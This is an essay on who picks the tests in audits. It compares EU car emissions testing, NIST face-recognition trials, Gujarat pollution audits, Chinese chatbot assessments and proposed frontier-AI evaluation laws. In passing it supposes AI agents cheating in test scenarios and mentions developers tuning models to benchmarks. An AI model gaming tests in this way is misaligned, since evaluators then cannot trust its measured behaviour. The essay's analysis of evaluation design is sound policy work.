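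Other developers also use outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists a METR report on the next version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) says xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, partly to test which requests it would refuse.

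The companies still control much of what these testers can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually under contracts the public can't see. The UK institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, so it made no claim about whether people could reliably monitor the model overall.

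Companies have become more open about outside testing, at least in some cases. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and had not answered when asked whether the UK or US government institutes had tested it. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on independent testing for each of three kinds of misuse.

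## What happened where regulators set the test

Even outside testers of AI models mostly work on terms the developer has agreed to. In some other industries, a public body sets the test, and several of these arrangements have lasted long enough to show how companies respond.

### European cars on a fixed laboratory cycle

A carmaker needs a national authority's approval before selling a new model in the EU. Approval requires a laboratory test of the car's carbon dioxide emissions, which are proportional to the petrol or diesel it burns. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds. Until 2017 this pattern was the New European Driving Cycle, which had last changed in the 1990s. It was public and the same for every car, so no carmaker could substitute an easier one.

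The test results began to matter more in 2009, when the EU set mandatory limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the limits and about 3% a year afterward. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

On the road, the improvement was much smaller. The emissions figures in the table come from the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The on-road estimates come from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel use. The gap is the difference between the on-road and official figures, as a percentage of the official figure.

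| Year | Official average for new cars (g/km) | Estimated on-road average (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 183 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 52 g/km over the whole period, while on-road emissions fell by 17 g/km, so about two thirds of the official improvement did not occur on the road. After 2009, that share was three quarters.

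Tietge and colleagues combined 15 sources covering 1.3 million cars in eight countries and found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption rose from 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. Drivers who log their fuel on a website may not be typical, but that is unlikely to explain the trend, because the gap rose in every source, including company fleets and magazine test drives.

Some of the growth came from air conditioning and entertainment systems, which became standard and use energy on the road but stay off in the laboratory. However, the studies that Tietge and colleagues reviewed attribute most of the growth to carmakers optimizing for the test and exploiting loopholes in it. One estimated that tolerances in the laboratory procedure accounted for more than half of the gap. Another attributed more than a third of the gap to the "road load", the resistance that the rollers apply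 to imitate air drag and friction. Manufacturers supplied the road-load values themselves, and independent laboratories measured higher ones. The gap also tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were tuning each new design to the test.

The regulator chose the driving pattern, but carmakers still supplied one of the main inputs and could choose who supervised the test. Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group, points out that a carmaker could seek EU-wide approval from any of 28 national authorities. The tests often took place in the carmaker's own laboratory, and the firms that witnessed them worked for a fee.

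The growing gap is a good example of *Goodhart's law*: when people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. In 2001, fuel use on the rollers was a decent guide to fuel use on the road. Once the limits applied, a change that saved fuel only on the rollers counted as much towards the target as one that saved fuel everywhere. The gap was already growing before the limits, though. It grew by about 1.3 percentage points a year before 2009 and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

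The gap levelled off after 2015. Tietge and colleagues suggest that manufacturers had met one target and had several years before the next, or that they had used up the loopholes. Either explanation would fit Goodhart's law, but the gap may also have levelled off because diesel cars, which have larger gaps, were losing market share and carmakers were by then under much closer scrutiny.

### A defeat device, a new cycle and road tests

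That scrutiny followed the Volkswagen scandal of September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel cars contained a "defeat device", software that turned on the controls for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, when it detected a laboratory test and turned them off on the road. This was fraud, whereas much of the tuning for carbon dioxide was legal. But the software could only work because the test was easy to recognize.

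From 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory cycle, the WLTP. The new cycle is longer and faster than the old one and takes account of optional extras, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024). The EU also introduced a road test for nitrogen oxides, and from 2021 it required new cars to carry a meter that records how much fuel they actually use.

The new cycle immediately gave more realistic figures. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, find that among cars first registered in 2018, the gap was 30% under the old cycle and about 8% under the new one. In the same drivers' logs, the gap under the new cycle widened to about 12% by 2023 and then appeared to stabilize. It
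 widened by less than one percentage point a year, compared with about three under the old cycle when the gap was growing fastest.

The fuel meters show a larger gap (18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023), probably because they include company cars, whose drivers have less reason to save fuel. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports the European Commission's first estimates for 2021 cars as 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel. Estimates of the remaining gap therefore vary with the data and the method, but all are well below 40%.

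The new cycle greatly understates emissions from plug-in hybrids. These cars can run on either electricity or fuel, so the official figure depends on how much electric driving the regulator assumes. Díaz and colleagues find that real emissions exceeded the official figure by 265% for cars registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023, mainly because people drive on electricity much less than the rules assume. Carmakers can benefit from this gap without tampering with anything, simply by selling more plug-in hybrids.

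Companies can still lobby the regulators who set their tests. The EU plans to correct the assumption behind plug-in hybrids' official emissions ratings in 2027, but The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that carmakers want it to cancel the correction.

Plug-in hybrids also weaken the overall results. Excluding fully electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that on-road emissions fell by only 1%. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because their estimate for ordinary cars uses drivers' logs for 2018 and fuel meters for 2023, and the meters give gaps about 5 to 7 points higher. Using logs for both years would give a fall of roughly 6%, still far short of 16%.

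The road test has worked better, at least for the pollutant it covers. The European Court of Auditors credits it with significantly reducing diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions. The European Commission (2017) designed it to cover a wide range of driving conditions with "a certain degree of unpredictability", which makes it harder to tune a car to one particular trip. But the rules still limit what counts as a valid trip, and the auditors warn that emissions could remain high outside those limits. The test was also lenient at first, allowing 168 mg/km, about twice the laboratory limit of 80 and above the 128 initially proposed.

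Fuel meters come closest to removing the test distribution, because they measure the cars' actual use. A carmaker can only improve the reading by making cars that burn less fuel when their owners drive them. The weak point is that the readings reach the regulator through manufacturers, who collected all those published so far. These cover about 42% of the relevant cars from 2021 and 13% of those from 2023. Manufacturers have an interest in the result, because the EU may use these data to adjust their targets from 2030.

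Díaz and colleagues checked whether the sample was representative and found that, after weighting, its average official emissions were within about 1 g/km of the whole fleet's. This is reassuring, but a sample could match the fleet on official emissions and still leave out the cars that burned the most fuel. There is no evidence that manufacturers have left out such cars, and data from the member states' own inspections would make this easier to rule out.

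Tests that a regulator prescribes also need enforcement. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that authorities in two of the three countries the court visited had not carried out the required checks on manufacturers.

### Face recognition on photographs the developers cannot see

The US standards institute NIST gives developers little control over the cases it uses to test their face-recognition software. Developers send NIST compiled programs. NIST runs every program on its own computers with the same photographs, which the developers never receive, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

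*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) used this procedure to compare error rates across demographic groups. According to NIST, the study covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The images came from four government collections: police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings.

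In one-to-one matching, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many matching, it searches a database for a face, as when police look for a suspect. A false positive means it matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative means it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

In one-to-one matching, Grother and colleagues found that false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In one-to-many matching, African American women had higher rates of false positives (Price 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*), which could lead to false accusations. The one-to-many result is narrower because it comes only from an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots.

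HSToday quotes Patrick Grother as saying that most of the algorithms showed demographic differences. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* emphasizes that six suppliers of search software had no detectable differences in false positives. The association represents the industry, but this is a fair reading of the results and an important one for buyers. A vendor that tested its own software on its own photographs could have claimed the same thing, and buyers would have had no good way to check.

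The size of the test also limits how much luck can improve a result. If software errs in 1% of a million independent comparisons, its measured error rate has a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. By the best-of-N arithmetic, a developer that submitted 27 identical versions and advertised the best would gain about 0.02 percentage points. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since many share a photograph, but the gain would still be much smaller than on a typical AI benchmark.

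The main limitation is that NIST can test only on photographs the government holds. Most show people facing a camera because an official required it. They represent border control and mugshot searches well, but footage from a shop's ceiling camera poorly. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a results page last updated in March 2025, cautions that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A low false negative rate on visa photographs may therefore reveal little about the rate on blurred video.

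Developers still decide whether to take part, and they can submit a program that differs from the one they sell. A developer that submits repeatedly can also learn from the published error rates which changes help on NIST's photographs, without seeing the photographs. This is slower than training on the test, and changes that help on millions of varied faces will usually help elsewhere too.

### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

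In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. As in New York, the audited party traditionally chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things together:

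- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

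Because the researchers assigned plants at random, their experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the history of car testing. But it can't show which of the changes mattered most. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, for example, a city that randomized only the choice of auditor might see little benefit.

The experiment also kept the same test, with the same pollutants, legal limits and method of measurement, and changed only the auditor's incentives. Changing incentives was the right remedy in Gujarat, where the problem was false readings. It would do less in New York, where a ratio can be correct but based on a pool or period that favors the employer, and where even an auditor with no reason to please the employer would need the employer's data.

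An engineer in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney and measure again. The equivalent in New York would be a second auditor who drew records directly from the employer's hiring system. Gujarat also had legal limits on emissions, so an honest reading could show that a plant was breaking the law. New York has no pass mark, so more honest audits there might not change how employers hire.

### Chatbots in China and medical images in the United States

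Providers of AI chatbots in China face two kinds of test, one they write themselves and one that officials run. The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard is recommended, covers 31 categories of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

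CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the previous version, describes a similar system in which providers carry out their own safety assessments. They use one question bank to check what a model writes and another to check what it refuses to answer. The second bank includes questions the model should answer, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

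The previous version required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample from the provider's question bank. Random sampling is little protection when the provider also writes the questions. If a model fails 300 of 2,000 questions, its pass rate is 85%. Adding 1,000 questions that it answers acceptably raises the rate to 90% without changing the model. Requiring the bank to cover every category limits how much a provider can pad it with easy questions, but doesn't prevent it.

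The officials' test is harder to prepare for. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was questioning models about topics including politics and President Xi Jinping. According to NBC Chicago, an employee of a Hangzhou company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting".

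This is one anonymous account, but it illustrates a drawback of secret tests. A company that doesn't know why it failed can't tell which change will fix the problem, so it may make its model refuse anything that seems risky. Euronews reports that the regulations have led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The regulator may have wanted these refusals. Whoever chooses the test instead of the company may also have an interest in the result.

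The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC, 2023), a project in the United States, collects scans from many hospitals, publishes about 80% of them for developers to use, and keeps the other 20% secret as test data. It uses stratified sampling to keep patient demographics similar in the two sets.

A developer that wants an independent result must submit a finished algorithm and specify the clinical task and the patients it is for. MIDRC runs the algorithm on suitable held-back scans in an isolated computing environment, and the result can go to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. It is reasonable for the developer to define the reference population because it knows what the product is for, but it does not pick the scans. A hospital whose patients or scanners differ from those in the collection would need its own test.

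### Secrecy, renewal and closeness to real use

The table compares the cases on the three features that seem to matter most.

| Test | Public or secret | Fixed or renewed | Closeness to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old EU laboratory cycle | Public | Fixed from the 1990s to 2017 | Moderate at first, then poor |
| New EU laboratory cycle | Public | Fixed, with a correction due in 2027 | Fairly close for ordinary cars, very poor for plug-in hybrids |
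| EU road test | Public rules, unpredictable trips | Varies from trip to trip | Close, within the permitted conditions |
| EU fuel meters | Public method | New readings every year | Real use itself |
| NIST face recognition | Secret photographs | Repeated for new software | Close for official photographs, weaker for video |
| Gujarat audits | Public limits | Same test, with surprise repeat measurements | Real emissions on the day of the visit |
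| Chinese officials' questions | Secret | Unclear | Covers politics and other topics |
| MIDRC scans | Secret | Can add newly collected scans | Real patients' scans |

A test that was public, fixed and unlike ordinary driving gave the worst results, but making the test public was probably not the main problem on its own. The way a fuel meter works is also public, yet a carmaker that optimizes for it has to save fuel on real roads. The less a test resembles real use, the more a company can gain by doing well only on the test, and the more useful it is to keep the test secret.

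Secrecy would have fixed only part of the problem with the old car test. Carmakers that didn't know the pattern of speeds could not have tuned engines to it so closely, but they would still have supplied flattering road-load values. Secrecy helps more with tests of face recognition and medical scans, because a developer that had the test images could train its software on them.

Renewing a test helps when the regulator does it promptly, which the EU did not. In 2011, the Commission's own research centre reported a significant discrepancy in nitrogen-oxide emissions, according to the European Court of Auditors. The road test became compulsory for new models in September 2017, six years later. Car models stay on sale for years, so even a slow regulator can test most of them with a corrected procedure. AI models are replaced faster, and those that a faulty benchmark had scored wrongly would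 be long out of use after six years.

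## Proposals for tests the audited party does not choose

A regulator that wants to stop a company from picking its own tests can publish a fixed set of cases, write a set and keep it secret, have an auditor draw cases at random from the company's records, or let an independent evaluator design the tests. Two milder options let the company keep choosing but limit what it can gain by requiring it either to register its tests before running them or to publish every result.

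In the table, "closed" means the audited party no longer makes the choice, and "open" means it still does. "Early" means it has to choose before seeing any result, and "visible" means it can't hide what it chose.

| Option | Version tested | Cases | Metric and comparison group | Number of tries | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test set fixed by the regulator | Open | Closed | Closed | Open, since the company can practise in private | Open unless the law requires it |
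| Held-back test set | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed if the tester limits entries | Closed if the tester publishes |
| Random draw from full records | Closed for tools in use | Closed | Open unless the law sets them | Closed | Open unless the law requires it |
| Independent evaluator's own tests | Partly open, since the company grants access | Closed | Closed | Partly open, since the company can limit the evaluator's time | Depends on the contract |
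| Tests registered in advance | Early | Early | Early | Early | Visible |
| Every result published | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible | Closed |

None of the six proposals stops an employer from deciding that its tool is exempt from the law, because they only work on companies that are already taking part.

### Public test sets and secret ones

Anyone can read the questions in a public test set, rerun the test and point out mistakes. The main objection is that the test becomes less reliable over time, because developers can train on it, deliberately or not. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, could fill in masked answers to MMLU questions 57% of the time, well above chance. A regulator can address this by replacing the questions on a fixed timetable. This would have helped with the European car test, whose driving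 cycle stayed the same for about two decades.

In hiring, a public test set may also be irrelevant to local use. A standard set of 10,000 résumés would show how two vendors' tools treat the same people, but it might include few people like those who apply to a particular hospital. The regulator could still compare tools on the standard set and judge each employer by its own records.

Wohnig and colleagues prefer secret questions. They want testers to run every model in the same sealed environment and retire a fixed share of the questions each round. Testers then publish the retired questions so that others can examine them, and never use them for scoring again. Before each round, testers also publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code computed from the file. If anyone later changes a question, the code no longer matches. Others can therefore check that the testers didn't alter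 the test after seeing the scores, but the hash doesn't show whether the questions were good.

Secret questions can leak. Face-recognition developers hand NIST a finished program, but AI companies guard their leading models closely, so a tester usually has to send the questions to the company's own servers. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions without help, and its developer has seen half of the old ones and made sure the model answers those correctly. The model would score 80% on the old questions and 60% on equally difficult new ones, and the tester would notice. If the developer had seen only a tenth of the old questions, the model would score 64% on them. With 800 old questions and 200 new ones, a gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The tester may therefore miss a small leak, although replacing old questions with new ones still limits the damage.

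The other serious objection is that nobody can contest a result without seeing the questions. Wohnig and colleagues point out that private benchmarks give their curators sole control over access, updates and scoring, and that AI evaluation has no appeals process. A company that fails may also have to guess why, as the Chinese chatbot developer did. Publishing retired questions helps, but by then the result has already had its effect. Letting a small panel examine disputed questions in confidence would be faster.

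Wohnig and colleagues have built a prototype of PeerBench, a system in which a network of outside validators writes and reviews the tests. It ranks validators by reputation and penalizes those who break the rules. This spreads the power to choose tests among many people, but some of them may have ties to the companies whose models they test.

### A simulated market with secret tests

Secret questions may also measure something slightly different from the public ones they replace. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores the consequences in a simulation.

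Their simulated market has six AI companies, each with its own level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. The simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds. In each round, companies decide where to invest, an evaluator publishes their scores, and 51 groups of customers can switch companies. By the end there are 13 benchmarks, each weighting the six areas differently. Customers choose partly by score, but their satisfaction depends on how good the model really is in the areas they need. Language models made the companies' decisions in some runs, and the companies followed fixed rules in others.

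Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it matches best. In the runs with language models, when they switched from all-public to all-secret benchmarks, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 and widened on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed on nine.

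The result follows from how the simulation represents secrecy. The secret version of a benchmark weights the six areas somewhat differently from the public version. If *c* is the list of a company's abilities and *w* the list of a benchmark's weights, the score changes by

$$\Delta=c\cdot(w_{\text{secret}}-w_{\text{public}})$$

Suppose there are only two areas, and a company rates 0.8 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. The public clinical benchmark gives 80% of its weight to knowledge, so the company scores 0.56. The secret version gives knowledge only 60%, which raises the score to 0.62. If clinical customers' satisfaction stays at 0.50, the gap between score and satisfaction doubles from 0.06 to 0.12.

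A benchmark mostly about reasoning might give reasoning 80% of the weight in its public version, for a score of 0.74, and 60% in its secret version, for a score of 0.68. With satisfaction at 0.60, secrecy narrows the gap between score and satisfaction from 0.14 to 0.08. Companies in the simulation had invested heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so secrecy tended to widen the gap where it shifted weight from a weaker area, such as knowledge, to a stronger one.

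Dave and colleagues also tried secret benchmarks with the same weights as the public ones. The pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of the runs. If real markets work similarly, an evaluator could avoid the problem by writing one large pool of questions and keeping a random part of it secret.

That is only a hypothesis. Dave and colleagues set the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs by hand, and the results depend on those choices. When they considered only customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. They haven't tested whether any real benchmark has secret questions with a different mix, and they state that the simulation "predicts no real market".

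### Why real records suit hiring

A hiring tool makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and the employer usually keeps a record of each one. These records cover the people an audit is supposed to be about, so an auditor with access to them doesn't have to invent a test.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* finds that an audited party can pick a sample that looks compliant when the full data are not, and that this is harder with larger samples. An auditor should therefore draw the sample itself or, where possible, use every record. Computing an impact ratio for 300,000 applicants takes hardly more work than computing one for 3,000.

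Random draws are most useful for checks that cost money per case. For example, an auditor could obtain a list of applicants from a separate source, such as the job site that received their applications, and look up 200 of them at random in the employer's file. If the employer had removed 2% of its applicants, the chance that all 200 would be in the file is

$$0.98^{200}\approx 0.018$$

so the auditor would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one omission. The auditor could also contact a random sample of the applicants who hadn't given their race or sex and ask for it. Some wouldn't answer, but this would probably say more about the missing group than the current audits do.

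The strongest objection is that records describe the past. A new tool has none, and last year's applicants may differ from next year's. An employer could use test data for a tool's first few months, then switch to real records by a set deadline. Privacy is also a concern, although an auditor can work on the employer's premises without taking copies. A random sample may also include too few people from small groups. A draw of 2,000 applicants would contain about 20 from a group that makes up 1% of the pool, so the auditor would need to sample such groups more heavily or use every record.

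### Why frontier models need new tasks

Random draws from past use work less well for the most advanced AI models, particularly before release. An unreleased model has no record of public use, and its predecessor's records consist of tasks that people thought a weaker model could do. The most dangerous uses are also very rare. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt to build a weapon, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Records are still useful for studying ordinary mistakes after release, but somebody has to invent the tasks that test for dangerous new abilities.

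An independent evaluator can choose the tests. The developer knows the model better, but it can share what it knows without controlling the tests. Independent evaluators also need earlier access so that they don't run out of time, as the UK AI Security Institute did with OpenAI's Astra.

Cost is a weaker objection for frontier models than for hiring tools, because frontier models have so few developers. If five companies each released six models a year and a team needed four weeks to test each one, the testing would take 120 weeks of work, or about three full-time teams, plus computing costs. This would be small compared with what the companies spend on training. Testing every hiring tool at every employer would be a much larger job.

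An evaluator can also give every company's models the same test, which makes them easier to compare, but the evaluator's choice of tasks still affects the ranking. Suppose a test of how often AI agents cheat has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each, and one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 5%. A single scenario in which only the second model cheated, and did so every time, could account for the whole gap. If a third model cheated in 61% of runs, at least 15 scenarios would be needed to account for its gap with the first, so that gap would depend much less on the evaluator's choices.

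### Registering tests and publishing all results

Registration works best when the data don't exist yet. In December, an employer could commit to auditing every application it receives in New York the following year, by job category and at the cut-off score it uses. It couldn't choose that year for its results, because nobody would have applied yet. A company that registers an AI benchmark may already have run it in private, so registration is more convincing if the company commits before it finishes training the model or before the evaluator has written the questions.

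The usual objection to registering test plans in advance is that testers often discover problems they hadn't planned to look for. Researchers can report unplanned tests separately and label them. A harder problem is that a company can register a plan and never publish the result. Readers would at least know which test is missing, but someone would still have to follow up.

A duty to publish every result would prevent selective disclosure, but could lead companies to run fewer tests. An employer that had to publish every trial calculation might make none, and then fail to notice a disparity it could have fixed. An AI company might search less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. The duty therefore has to come with a minimum set of required tests.

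Publishing everything would also reveal dangerous details of weapons tests and overwhelm readers with minor results. A company could instead give the full list to a regulator and publish only the number of tests it ran. In the best-of-ten example, knowing just the number of tries reduced the share of bad models a reader accepted from 82% to 6%.

### Proposals for hiring audits

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws, based on their study of New York. Several would make selective reporting easier to detect. Employers would submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public web page, where new audits could not overwrite old ones. Each report would give the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data cover. Auditors would also have to explain how they collected, combined and filtered the data, which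 should help readers identify pooled results that several employers have posted as their own.

Another recommendation concerns applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Auditors would publish the tool's selection rate for these applicants, as well as their number. In the earlier example, the tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from one group, another 50 applicants were of unknown group, and the group's true impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. Suppose that the audit also disclosed that the tool had selected ten of those 50. The lowest possible ratio would then assume that the group included all 40 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, and the highest would assume the reverse:

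$$\frac{45/140}{0.50}\approx 0.64\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{55/110}{0.50}=1.00$$

One extra figure would cut the range from 0.67 to 0.36, at almost no cost to the employer.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend changes that would let the auditor choose more of the tests and the employer fewer. They want auditors to have greater access where feasible, for example through a connection that lets them run whatever tests they like without seeing the vendor's code. They also want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores, not just at the median. Finally, they want the law to give clear guidance on which data are representative.

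Employers would have to register a compliant audit with the agency before using a tool. An employer could still compare several datasets and register the audit it liked best, because it would be registering a finished audit rather than a plan made before seeing the results. Gerchick and colleagues accept that their recommendations are probably not enough. They leave other problems for future work, including how to stop companies from shopping among auditors for a favourable opinion.

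### Audits of whole AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose that private organizations, both for-profit and non-profit, regularly audit leading AI developers. The auditors would define the metrics and criteria instead of only checking the tests a company has selected. They could change the scope of an audit as problems emerged, and would protect their criteria against gaming. Companies could not influence the conclusions, but they could correct factual errors, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody can contest a result.

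The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced companies to reach Level 2 soon, where auditors would get more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Until they are, even an auditor who picks every test may have to trust the company about some basic facts, such as whether the model it provides is the one it uses.

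Auditors who compete for clients have a reason to choose easy tests. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an oversight body like the one for auditors of US public companies. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that how auditors are paid matters a lot. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more demand for these assessments.

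### Who would choose under the new laws

In the European Union, the Commission can now choose tests itself. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Dave and colleagues note that the Act also requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardized protocols. Companies will therefore still run many of the tests, and the Commission can check them with its own evaluations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption places companies' pre-release testing outside the law.

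The United States has no such law yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, so the government would choose the tests.
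- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing, within a system set up by the regulator.
- **The FRONTIER Act** also relies on independent organizations but has no binding federal safety standards, which would probably leave them more freedom to choose tests.

Supporters of the SAFE AI Act stress independence from the companies. "No industry gets to police itself," its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs argued in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Other Democrats have called for something similar. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Schiff supported "truly independent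 monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) and later introduced the MONITOR Act.

Supporters of private verifiers doubt that government can keep up. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, prefers "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could make testing faster and cheaper, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers if developers choose and pay them.

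The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry that has to start from nothing. But it warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the responsible agency has enough staff and tools to keep pace with each release. A government tester with too few experts might end up accepting the companies' own tests.

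Any of these laws would take time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months after it passed, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Meanwhile, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, as Hashim and colleagues report. Unless the White House restricts whom they can hire, developers can look for an auditor whose tests they like.

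### An AI company's own plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wording of the law would determine whether outside testers could choose the tests, because a company can hire an outside tester and still specify what to test.

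David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Established companies can benefit from strict rules as well as weak ones, because a test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for Anthropic but could keep a small competitor out of the market.

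The law can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the original FRONTIER Act required audits only of large developers. The government can also reduce the advantage by paying for the tests. Letting companies choose their own tests already favours large companies, as private testing on Chatbot Arena did.

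Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic has its own interests in mind has some support from people who want stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim's concern was that Anthropic would get rules that were too weak, rather than that it would burden its competitors. Amodei's November plan appears stricter than that draft, but either objection is a reason not to let AI companies write the part of the law that decides who chooses the tests.
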